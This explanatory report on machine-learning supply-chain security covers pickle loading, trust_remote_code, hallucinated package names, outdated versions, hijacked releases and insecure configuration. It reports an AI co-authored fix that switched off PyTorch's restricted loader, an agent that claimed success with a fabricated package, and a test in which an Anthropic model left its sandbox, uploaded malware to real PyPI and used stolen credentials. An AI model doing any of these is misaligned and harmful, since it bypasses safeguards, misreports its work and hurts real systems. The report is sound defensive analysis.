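The trust_remote_code argument can allow untrusted code to run even when a model's parameters are in a safe format. Some models on Hugging Face have designs that the standard libraries don't include, so their developers supply Python files that define the missing parts. If the caller sets trust_remote_code=True, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads those files and runs them on the caller's machine.

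### A failed load and its quick fix

FastSAM is an open-source program that outlines the objects in a picture. Its official model file contains classes from the Ultralytics library, which are not on PyTorch's short list, so the file stopped loading by default in PyTorch 2.6. In *Fix compatibility with PyTorch 2.6+ and matplotlib >=3.6*, the GitHub user Xyc2016 (2026) proposed a repair in a commit that names Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The version that GitHub's Copilot reviewed added `weights_only=False` to the calls in a function named `torch_safe_load`.

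Copilot flagged the change in a review comment because the new setting brought back full pickle loading. It recommended trying the restricted loader first and using the unrestricted one only for a narrow set of trusted files, or after the user had explicitly agreed or seen a clear warning. The pull request's description gives a version of this approach, in which the program tries the restricted loader and, if that fails, prints a warning and loads the file without restrictions.

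That fallback gives very little protection. A malicious file makes the restricted loader fail because it calls a function that isn't on the list. The program then catches the error and loads the same file again with pickle's restrictions removed. The user gets a warning, but in an unattended job the warning goes into a log. Copilot's suggestion of a narrow set of trusted files would have been much safer, because a file from anywhere else would have stayed blocked.

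This is one case, and the pull request was still open. A co-author line doesn't show how much of the change the model wrote or what the user asked for, and nobody reported an attack through this change. But it's easy to see why a coding agent would make it. When a restricted load fails, PyTorch shows an error message, which a user reproduces in the forum post *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*. The first remedy in the message is to set weights_only to False, which "will likely succeed" but should be done only if the user trusts the source of the file. This gives an agent a quick way past the error, but the agent usually has little information about who made the file.

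Suppose the shop's employee finds a model on Hugging Face that a university group trained on pictures of packaging, and asks an agent to retrain it on the shop's photographs. The load fails because the file contains a custom class, so the agent sets weights_only=False. The tests then load the university's genuine file and get a label back, and the employee accepts the change. Some months later, an attacker steals the group's Hugging Face password and replaces the file with one that runs a command before it builds the same model. The shop's code hasn't changed since the tests passed, but its weekly job downloads the latest version of the file. The command reads the job's credentials and copies the customer photographs, and then the training finishes with its normal accuracy.

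A test that checked whether an attack has its effect, without requiring any particular defence, would have caught the problem on the first day. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, generate such tests for general software. They accept a set of tests only if at least one fails on a vulnerable version of the program and passes on a repaired one. For the shop, a test could load a file whose only hidden instruction is to create an empty folder, and fail if the folder appears. The agent's repair would fail this test, while a restricted loader or a program that didn't use pickle would pass.

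People switch the protection off for the same reason. Kellas and colleagues describe how the maintainers of Flair, a text-processing library, disabled the restricted loader because their own models wouldn't load with it. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), since updated, lists this as CVE-2026-3071, a public identifier for the vulnerability. This is harder to spot than the FastSAM change because the unsafe argument is inside the library. A script that loads a Flair model doesn't mention torch.load or weights_only, no matter who writes it.

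### How many models still depend on pickle

A tool cannot simply avoid pickle, because many popular models are available only in that format. Kellas and colleagues measured the formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, in March 2025, 16,661 repositories met that threshold, and 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. Many of these also offered the model in safetensors, Hugging Face's safer format. Repositories that offered only pickle still accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

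The researchers then measured how often PyTorch's restricted loader would reject models in popular repositories. They listed the functions and classes that each model file called in the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, without running the files. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would reject. These 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Together, the rejected files used 36 functions and classes that weren't on PyTorch's allowed list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

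The 15% figure covers only popular repositories that offer nothing but pickle, so the share of all models that fail is smaller. Nearly 85% of these repositories would load with the protection on, so an AI tool that routinely writes weights_only=False usually disables it unnecessarily. But the remaining 15% is large enough that many users will eventually hit the error and look for a quick way around it.

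Pickle still seems to be widely used. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters.

### Python files that come with the model

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted how many models on five hubs come with their own Python code.

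| Hub | Share with custom loading code | Repositories with such code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Only a small share of the models on the large hubs have custom code, but some of them are very popular. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China whose release in January 2025 coincided with a surge in repositories with custom code. On Hugging Face, 64% of the models with custom code generate text. An ordinary image classifier like the shop's rarely needs custom code, so if an agent has set trust_remote_code=True for one, someone should check why.

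Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and scanned those files with several tools. Bandit reported at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were assert statements, which check assumptions and seldom matter for security. Semgrep reported problems in 4.6%. About two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, so a model's custom code can itself load a pickle file without restrictions, whatever the user's own script does. A malware scanner found matches in 7% of the repositories, but most were for the signature of a 3D graphics format.

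These results are better evidence of careless code than of attacks. The larger concern is that a repository's owner, or someone who takes over the owner's account, can change the Python files at any time. Bandit found 3,803 places in the Hugging Face code that downloaded from Hugging Face unsafely. Siddiq and colleagues list loading a model without specifying its revision (an exact saved version) as one of the persistent bad habits.

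As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic security scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. None of the hubs provided an isolated environment for custom code that runs during loading.

The researchers also read 612 discussions among developers, mostly on GitHub. Many participants thought that trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning the model to a specific revision. AI tools learn from discussions like these, and a user who shares the misunderstanding is unlikely to question trust_remote_code when it appears in generated code.

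### Malicious files already in circulation

Attackers do upload such files. *From .pth to p0wned* describes four PyTorch files that the security company Rapid7 found under one Hugging Face account. Loading one of them with torch.load ran a command that downloaded more software. The final download was a remote-access program, which lets an attacker run commands and transfer files on the victim's machine. It connected to its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hid the operator's server.

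The files were easy to spot. Two were 495 bytes long, too small to contain a working image model, while a real ResNet-50 file is about 100 million bytes. Hugging Face already showed a warning beside them, and Rapid7 doesn't report that anyone loaded one by accident. An attacker who wants people to load a malicious file by accident has to do more, for instance by giving it a name that people or AI tools will mistake for a popular model's.

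Other collections suggest that malicious models are usually pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues gathered 79 malicious pickle files from Hugging Face, and cite earlier work in which 95% of the malicious models found there were pickle-based. The known malicious files steal credentials, collect information about the machine or open a connection that lets an attacker send commands, according to research that Kellas and colleagues summarise. One study they cite found that the rate of malicious uploads had grown fivefold in a year. Seventy-nine files is a tiny number compared with more than a million uploads, and nobody knows how many victims there have been.

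A team's own files can be dangerous too. A long training job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model so far, and loads the latest one if it has to restart. When PyTorch's developers explained the change of default, they cited an incident at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which an intern attacked a large training cluster by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. The intern was an insider, but anyone who can write to a team's storage bucket could do the same. So a team that loads only its own models has good reason to relax only if few people and programs can replace them.

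### Safe settings that failed

Before PyTorch 2.6.0, AI-generated code could be vulnerable even if it used the restricted loader. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let an attacker run commands through a model file even when the program loaded it with weights_only=True.

A second flaw lasted longer, affecting all versions before 2.10.0 (GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted loader failed to check some of the instructions it allowed, so an attacker didn't need a forbidden function. One of these instructions was SETITEM, which stores a value in a dictionary. A crafted file could apply it to an object that wasn't a dictionary, or declare the wrong size for a block of data in the file. Either trick could corrupt the program's memory, which might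 let an attacker run code. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw in January 2026, it had no record of anyone exploiting it.

Keras, another widely used machine learning library, has a safe mode for loading models. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) shows how a file could bypass it. A Keras model file contains a settings file that lists the model's layers. One type of layer lets Keras use a component from PyTorch, and the settings file stores that component as encoded text. To rebuild the component, Keras decoded the text and passed it to torch.load with weights_only=False. A malicious pickle hidden in the settings file could therefore run even if the user had asked for safe mode. HiddenLayer told the Keras developers on 30 July 2025, who published a fix two weeks later.

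After the repair, the same Keras method in version 3.15.0 would still load an unsafe pickle if a program called it directly, outside safe mode, according to OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (July 2026). The problem affects programs that rebuild single layers from a stranger's settings, but not those that load whole models in safe mode.

In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, setting trust_remote_code=False did not always stop untrusted code from running. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) traces the flaw to the placement of the check, which was in the function that downloads a model rather than the one that runs the model's Python files. If the model was already on the user's disk, Diffusers skipped both the download and the check, and ran any Python files it found. If a user named one repository for the model and another for its custom pipeline (the code that controls how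 the model generates images), Diffusers checked the first repository but ran code from the second. The developers fixed this by moving the check to a point that all such code has to pass through. GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41* describes a related bypass and argues that it is a separate defect. Its fix also makes the library stop with an error if trust_remote_code is False.

| Library and setting | Vulnerability | Affected versions | Fixed in |
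|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | CVE-2025-32434 | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | CVE-2026-24747 | before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | CVE-2025-49655 | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| Diffusers, trust_remote_code=False | CVE-2026-44513 | before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

Generated code can therefore contain the right argument and still be exploitable if the AI tool also wrote a requirements file with an old version number. Upgrading isn't always easy. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't move to version 2.6.0 tried to copy ten changes into the old version and got a series of errors. The reply was that adapting the fix to such an old version probably made no sense, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do in general.

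That advice is sound for a team that trains everything itself, but it doesn't help the shop much, because the shop, like most small teams, starts from a model that a stranger made. The settings are still worth using, because an attacker needs a specific flaw to get past them, which isn't necessary when loading is unrestricted. But they depend on developers having put a check on every path to the dangerous function, and the developers of both Keras and Diffusers had missed one.

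### What the remedies cost

Safetensors, a format for parameter files that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Loading a file therefore takes very few operations, none of which call a function named in the file. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel fall between Safetensors and pickle in security. They permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, although the researchers knew of no real attacks that had done so.

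A drawback of safetensors is that the file doesn't include the model's design. Standard libraries already contain the design of a ResNet-50, but a new type of model may need its author's Python code, and loading that code with trust_remote_code=True brings back the risk that the format removed. Somebody also has to convert old pickle files, which normally requires loading each one once, preferably on a machine with no credentials. Authors often leave the pickle version in the repository afterwards, where older scripts can still load it. A safetensors file can also hold a model backdoor as easily as any other model file.

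Most PyTorch files load normally with the restrictions set by weights_only=True. When a file fails, the user can approve the missing class by name and keep the other restrictions. This is much better than setting weights_only=False, and an agent can do it just as quickly if told to. It can take a few rounds, though, and the user who posted the PyTorch error had already approved one NumPy function when the load failed again. Each approval also requires some judgement. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of getattr, a basic Python function for reading part of an object. Attackers can exploit it, but it also appears in settings files that the Transformers library routinely saves. If an agent approves every name in the error message until the file loads, the result is little safer than turning the protection off.

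Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes those judgements automatically. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which classes and functions a benign model from that library could need, and blocks everything else while the file loads. The researchers tested it on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some that they had constructed. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Users of the remaining benign models, about one in five, would face the same temptation as before. An attacker might also do damage by combining functions that PickleBall permits.

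File scanners take the opposite approach and look for known dangerous functions. Hugging Face runs several of them on every upload at no cost to the user. But Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms. For example, one of the scanners displays a warning on a popular Flair model that Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found harmless. After enough false alarms, people stop reading the warnings. Attackers can also evade scanners, so a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe.

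Comparisons between these tools often use a score called F1, which combines two quantities:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and R is the share of malicious files that the tool flags. Ohayon and colleagues report that existing scanners scored between 7% and 63% on their own collection of 727 files, while SafePickle scored 90%. SafePickle uses machine learning to recognise malicious patterns of instructions. On PickleBall's test files, they report scores of 81% for SafePickle and 76% for PickleBall.

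That last comparison is less favourable to SafePickle than it looks. In PickleBall's own evaluation, it caught every malicious file, so R is 1. It also blocked 51 harmless files, so P is 84/(84 + 51), or 62%. The resulting F1 of 77% is very close to the reported score, so PickleBall probably lost points only through false alarms. F1 gives equal weight to blocking a harmless model and loading a malicious one. The shop would lose an afternoon to the first error, but it could lose the customer photographs to the second. On the other hand, PickleBall needs a separate policy for each library, which makes it harder to set up than a scanner, as Ohayon and colleagues rightly say.

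Model file scanners also miss the Python code that trust_remote_code runs. Siddiq and colleagues tried four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses, on the repositories in their study. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect stored model files.

The shop in the example could have avoided the replaced file with a simpler remedy than any of these. When a program downloads a model from Hugging Face, it can request one exact revision, identified by a long code, instead of the latest version. If the shop had fixed the revision on the day the tests passed, the weekly job would have kept loading the university's original file after the attacker replaced it. Fixing the revision takes one extra argument and protects the model's Python files as well as its parameters. It doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start, and the shop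 would have to change the revision by hand whenever it wanted a newer model.

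## Packages and models that AI tools invent, choose or install

Pinning a model's revision determines which model file the shop's job loads, but the job also needs libraries, and the AI tool usually picks those too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that installing a Python library can run its code before any program uses it. A wrong name in an install command can therefore do as much damage as a malicious model file.

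### How an invented name becomes an attack

Suppose the shop's employee asks an AI tool for a script that downloads a model from Hugging Face, and the script begins by installing a package named "huggingface-cli". The correct package is huggingface_hub, but the wrong name looks right because huggingface-cli, a command which that package supplies, was for years what people typed to download models. When LLMs began recommending huggingface-cli as a package, PyPI had no package with that name.

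To exploit such a hallucinated package, an attacker asks popular LLMs many ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in the answers and checks which ones don't exist. The attacker then registers a missing name and uploads malicious code under it. Later, somebody else asks a similar question and the LLM produces the same name. The install command, which would have failed before, now fetches and runs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the attacker needs little more than an email address, because neither PyPI nor npm, the main package index for JavaScript, reviews first-time uploads.

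Bar Lanyado of the company Lasso Security tested the idea by registering huggingface-cli as an empty, harmless package. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the name ended up in the install instructions of a large technology company's open-source repository, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026). The download count overstates the number of potential victims, because mirrors and malware scanners also fetch new packages. The install instructions are better evidence, because somebody put the name there and everyone who followed them would have run whatever the package contained.

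A coding agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can look for the right name. This protects the user only until somebody registers the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) makes the same objection to tools that check whether a package exists. Agents also don't always fix the error properly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments with projects that needed an unobtainable package, so an agent could make the tests pass only by building a substitute or changing the tests. One tool, SetupX, sometimes reported success after the tests had passed with a fabricated package.

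### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often LLMs invent packages, in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 LLMs write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from any install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist, and these had 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

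An attacker exploiting an invented package name needs AI tools to repeat it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The name appeared in all ten answers in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took the names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models to list them. Still, the best model of 2024 also had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models had improved little. The large gap between commercial and open-weight models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2. Every model named nonexistent packages at a higher rate in Python than in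 JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

All five models invented 104 package names in common. These account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions in the study, or 42%, so an attacker who registered a few of them could reach a large share of users, whichever model those users chose. But an attacker couldn't register all 104. PyPI blocks some names, and four of the JavaScript names belong to an organisation that controls everything under its prefix. The models also answered identical questions, which makes shared names more likely than in ordinary use.

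*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which analysed code from real conversations, gives some reason to doubt that invented names recur so often. In its sample from newer models, 21 of 325 JavaScript packages did not exist, and each of those appeared only once. That sample is much smaller than Churilov's, which had about 40,000 answers per model, so it could easily have missed names that recur occasionally.

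People do register a few of the names that models invent. In November 2026, Churilov looked up 2,282 names that had not existed when the models produced them and found that 25 (1.1%) now existed. One had carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some. The models also suggested 23 other names that had hosted malware before the indexes removed it.

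None of these studies tested agents that can search an index before installing anything. Churilov thinks such searches could eliminate the problem, but smaller models running on a user's own machine may still have rates like those of 2024.

### The arithmetic of exposure

The expected number of harmful installations is a product of five quantities:

I = N × h × r × a × u

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
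|---|---|---|---|
| N | New Python projects set up with AI tools in a month | 100,000 | Illustrative |
| h | Share of set-ups with an invented package | 5% | Churilov found 3.9% to 5.9% of Python answers |
| r | Share of invented names that recur | 43% | Spracklen and colleagues, same question asked again |
| a | Share of recurring names that somebody has registered | 1% | Churilov, over about six months |
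| u | Share installed without a check | 50% | Illustrative |

The first two values give 5,000 set-ups with an invented name. In 2,150 of them the name is one that recurs, and in about 21 of those somebody has registered it. Half of these users install the package without checking it, which gives about 11 installations a month, or one for every 9,300 set-ups. If every registered name were malicious, all 11 would be harmful. If only one in 25 were, as in Churilov's confirmed count, there would be about one harmful installation every two months.

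An attacker can get more installations than this by choosing names well. If the attacker's packages covered 10% of the recurring names, weighted by how often they appear, the result would be about 108 installations a month. Agents that install packages without asking would push u towards 100% and nearly double the installations. Agents that look names up first would reduce h, perhaps to almost nothing. The calculation treats the five quantities as independent, though an attacker is more likely to register a name that comes up often.

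So the shop runs little risk from a single set-up. The attack makes sense because one free registration can reach every user who gets the same answer. Companies also install far more than one package a month. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the security company Bloom Security found AI agents installing about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to nearly 350 on a developer's. The higher figure is doubtful, because the same article reports two or three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or fewer than 100 a month.

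### Model names that lead to a stranger's files

The same confusion can happen with models, even when nobody has invented a name. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads a model with a function that accepts either the path to a folder on the user's disk or the name of a repository on the Hugging Face hub. A string such as "checkpoints/parcel-model" could be either. The library loads the model from the local folder if that folder exists. Otherwise, it looks on the hub for an account named "checkpoints" and downloads its model named "parcel-model".

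This could easily happen to the shop. Its agent saves the trained classifier in a folder named "checkpoints" and writes a script to load it from there. The employee shares the code with a colleague but leaves out the model file because it is large. The folder is missing on the colleague's machine, so the script tries to download the model from Hugging Face, where whoever owns the "checkpoints" account can choose what the script receives.

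Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* demonstrates this with an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company. The sample set trust_remote_code=True, so Checkmarx could run its own code on the machine of anyone who ran the sample without having the local model. Without that setting, the program would still have used a stranger's model, which could contain a backdoor. Checkmarx registered "checkpoints" and several similar account names to keep attackers from taking them. Other users already owned names such as "output", "result" and "tmp", though Checkmarx found no malicious activity in those accounts.

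Checkmarx examined published code and did not test AI tools. But LLMs learn from official samples, and a reviewer can easily mistake the path for an ordinary local folder. Writing "./checkpoints/parcel-model" or setting local_files_only=True restricts the search to the user's disk.

Abandoned accounts create a similar problem. If the university group that trained the shop's starting model closes its account and the hub lets someone else take the name, the shop's old script will request the model from the new owner. Bloom Security found a comparable weakness in a system for publishing npm packages. According to Adebayo, the system identified trusted GitHub repositories by name instead of by permanent identifier, which exposed more than 1,500 packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

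### Old versions with known flaws

An AI tool can choose a real package and still recommend a version with a published vulnerability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten LLMs 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state library versions. Of the tasks where a model stated versions, between 37% and 56% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. In most of those cases, the vulnerability had become public before the date the model's training data ends.

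The models tended to choose the same few popular releases, which were 9 to 31 months older than the models' training cutoffs. A version that has been out for two years appears in far more public files than one from last month. In one example, an LLM chose version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library, which installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities. A vulnerability matters only if the program uses the affected part of the library, so these percentages don't show how many programs an attacker could exploit.

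Agents declare outdated versions much less often when they can use a package manager. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that needed a library but didn't name one. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of valid runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Neither declared an outdated Python package in any Python run (21 for Opus 5.5 and 23 for DeepSeek), mainly because the agents used a command that looks up the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, has no such command, and all 60 runs involving it had an outdated version. In a new project, the shop's Python libraries would probably be current, but the file that starts its weekly retraining might not be.

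These tests concern new projects, but in an existing project an agent has to work with older code. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined dependency changes in pull requests from 2,807 popular repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version whose vulnerability was already public in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Switching to the patched version would have required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the human ones.

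The researchers couldn't tell whether people and agents had worked on similar tasks, so the gap may come from differences in the tasks. The 2.46% is also far below Wang and colleagues' figures, partly because it counts single packages while theirs count whole tasks, and partly because that team asked the models to give versions from memory.

In machine learning code, an outdated choice can also bring back the loading flaws that PyTorch, Keras and Diffusers have since fixed.

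### Genuine packages that attackers took over

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to more than a hundred LLMs. An AI tool could reasonably recommend it if the shop wanted an LLM to suggest labels for its photographs. But on 21 October 2026, attackers published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from machines that installed it.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that somebody put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM's developers use to run AI agents. They removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and took a GitHub token that let the agents open pull requests. The token also gave owner access to every repository in the organisation.

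With that access, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers and redirected the release process to a lookalike repository. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but that week the developers had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM wrote that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed it.

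AI tools were therefore indirectly involved. An agent system held the token that the attacker stole, and the token had much broader rights than an agent needs to open a pull request. Nothing suggests that an AI tool wrote the malicious code or leaked the key.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents, suffered a similar attack on 17 November 2026. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 searched for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build and deploy software. They did this each time Python started, even if the program never used the library. The known facts suggest an ordinary hijack that didn't involve an AI coding tool.

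Aikido, a security company, estimates that the malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, or 4.4 a minute on average, which suggests around 200 downloads in that time. A project was exposed if it requested "version 1.26 or later" and installed its libraries during those 45 minutes. An open-ended request like this allows the newest release, so Sharma and colleagues count it as up to date in their test of agents, but it also allows a hijacked release.

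### The package an Anthropic model uploaded

In one 2026 incident, the attacker was an AI model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

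Inside the test environment, the model found set-up instructions for the company's new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it. It found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, opened a PyPI account and uploaded malicious code to the real PyPI.

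Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that everything was simulated. Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it also says the model did not behave as well as Anthropic wants. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models.

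Anthropic did not name the package in that statement. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) identifies it as mlflow-ui, a name that resembles MLflow, a popular tool for recording machine learning experiments. PyPI's public records show that the account uploaded it on 18 July and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, whereas Anthropic says it was available for roughly an hour. The real MLflow package had 778,243 downloads that day, so a malicious package that reached even a small share of its users would have done far more damage.

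This was a deliberate attack within a test, and the missing name came from a document rather than being invented by an AI tool. But the attack exploited the same weakness as slopsquatting, and it shows that an agent can carry out every step by itself, from noticing the missing name to using the stolen credentials.

### Controls on what enters the pipeline

A lock file lists every package a project uses, including those its libraries need, with an exact version and a checksum for each. Python's installer can refuse anything that doesn't match. If the shop had created its lock file before 21 October, its weekly job would have kept installing the older, clean version of LiteLLM. An earlier attack gives some evidence that this works. Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, but one way of deploying it used fixed versions and was not affected, according to LiteLLM's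 *Security Update*.

A lock file doesn't check whether the packages it lists were good choices. If an agent creates it with an invented package or a hijacked release, the file records the malicious package's checksum, and every later install from it includes the same malware. It also keeps old vulnerabilities in place until somebody updates it. Letting an agent rewrite the lock file whenever an installation fails removes most of the protection.

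A waiting period covers some of this gap by refusing any release that is less than, say, three days old. The malicious releases described above all disappeared quickly:

| Package | Date in 2026 | Time available on PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | About 40 minutes |
| mlflow-ui | 18 July | Between 18 minutes and about an hour |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
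| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 17 November | About 45 minutes |

Even a one-day wait would have avoided all four attacks. But somebody caught these attacks quickly, and a patient attacker could leave a harmless-looking package in place until the waiting period had passed. Security companies scan new releases, so malware can still be discovered even if everybody waits to install them. A researcher at one of these companies reported the October version of LiteLLM 27 minutes after it appeared.

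Waiting also delays security fixes. Sharma and colleagues take the opposite approach with YUL, a program that checks each package version an agent writes against the public index. It blocks outdated versions and nonexistent package names, and returns the version to use. With YUL, the agents moved to the latest release in 93% of the outdated Opus 5.5 runs and 96% of the DeepSeek ones. But if an agent had requested an older, clean version of LiteLLM during those 104 minutes in October, YUL would have directed it to the malicious one. A better rule would be to use the newest release that has passed the waiting period, with an exception when a new release fixes a serious vulnerability that affects the project.

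A program should enforce whichever rule a team chooses. Wang and colleagues found that asking LLMs to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them versions from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable versions.

An approved list is the strongest defence against invented names, because a package that nobody has approved won't install, even if it exists. The shop needs perhaps a dozen libraries and could check them in an afternoon, though each one installs others too. The list is more work for a research team that tries new libraries every week, because someone has to review each request, and a reviewer who approves everything within seconds adds little protection. An approved list also doesn't stop a hijack, because a hijacked package such as LiteLLM would already have been on it.

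A private mirror, a team's own copy of the packages it uses, is a convenient place to apply both the list and the waiting period. It protects very little if it automatically fetches whatever an agent requests from PyPI. The team also has to block direct access to other sources. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that agents install from untrusted indexes almost unconditionally when a project's instructions tell them to.

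Fixing a model's revision gives much of the protection that a lock file gives for packages. If a stranger takes over the university group's account name and uploads a different model, the shop's request for the old revision will fail instead of loading the new file. The shop will then have no starting model unless it kept its own copy of the original.

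## Configuration that exposes training and deployment systems

Even if every package and model in the shop's pipeline is genuine, an outsider could still get in through the settings around them. These settings control who can connect to a service, whether callers must log in, and what a program may do once it runs. An AI tool writes them into Dockerfiles, start-up commands, build workflows and infrastructure code, which a cloud provider uses to create servers, storage and permissions. Terraform is the most widely used language for infrastructure code.

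### Settings that work at once

Unsafe configuration, like unrestricted model loading, often starts as a quick fix. When a locked-down service refuses a connection or denies access to a file, loosening one setting makes the error go away.

| Component | Unsafe setting | Why it is tempting | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook server | No password or token | The page opens without a login | Run any Python code, since notebooks exist to run code |
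| Experiment tracker | No login | Training scripts can record results without credentials | Read results and replace stored models |
| Model server | Accepts connections on every network address | Colleagues and other containers can connect | Query the model freely and look for administrative functions |
| Container | Runs as administrator (root) | No errors about file permissions | Change anything inside the container, with a better chance of breaking out |
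| Cloud role | Full access to all storage | No "access denied" errors | Copy or alter every bucket after taking over one program |
| Configuration file | Contains a password or access key | The program connects without further set-up | Use the key from another machine until somebody revokes it |
| Build workflow | Puts a stranger's text into a command | It works for every ordinary text | Run commands with the project's credentials |

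The address a server listens on is easy to misjudge. A server listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all of the machine's network interfaces. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 usually fails because callers are outside the container, so MLflow's documentation lists 0.0.0.0 as typically required there. Whether the internet can reach the server then depends on which ports the container publishes and on the cloud's firewall rules, so a reviewer may have to read three files to tell whether the address is safe.

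A missing login can also go unnoticed while a server accepts connections only from its own machine. The model server described in Roboflow's documentation normally works this way, and it requires no access key unless the user configures one. If an agent changes the address the server listens on so that a colleague can connect, without setting a key, anyone else on the same network can connect too.

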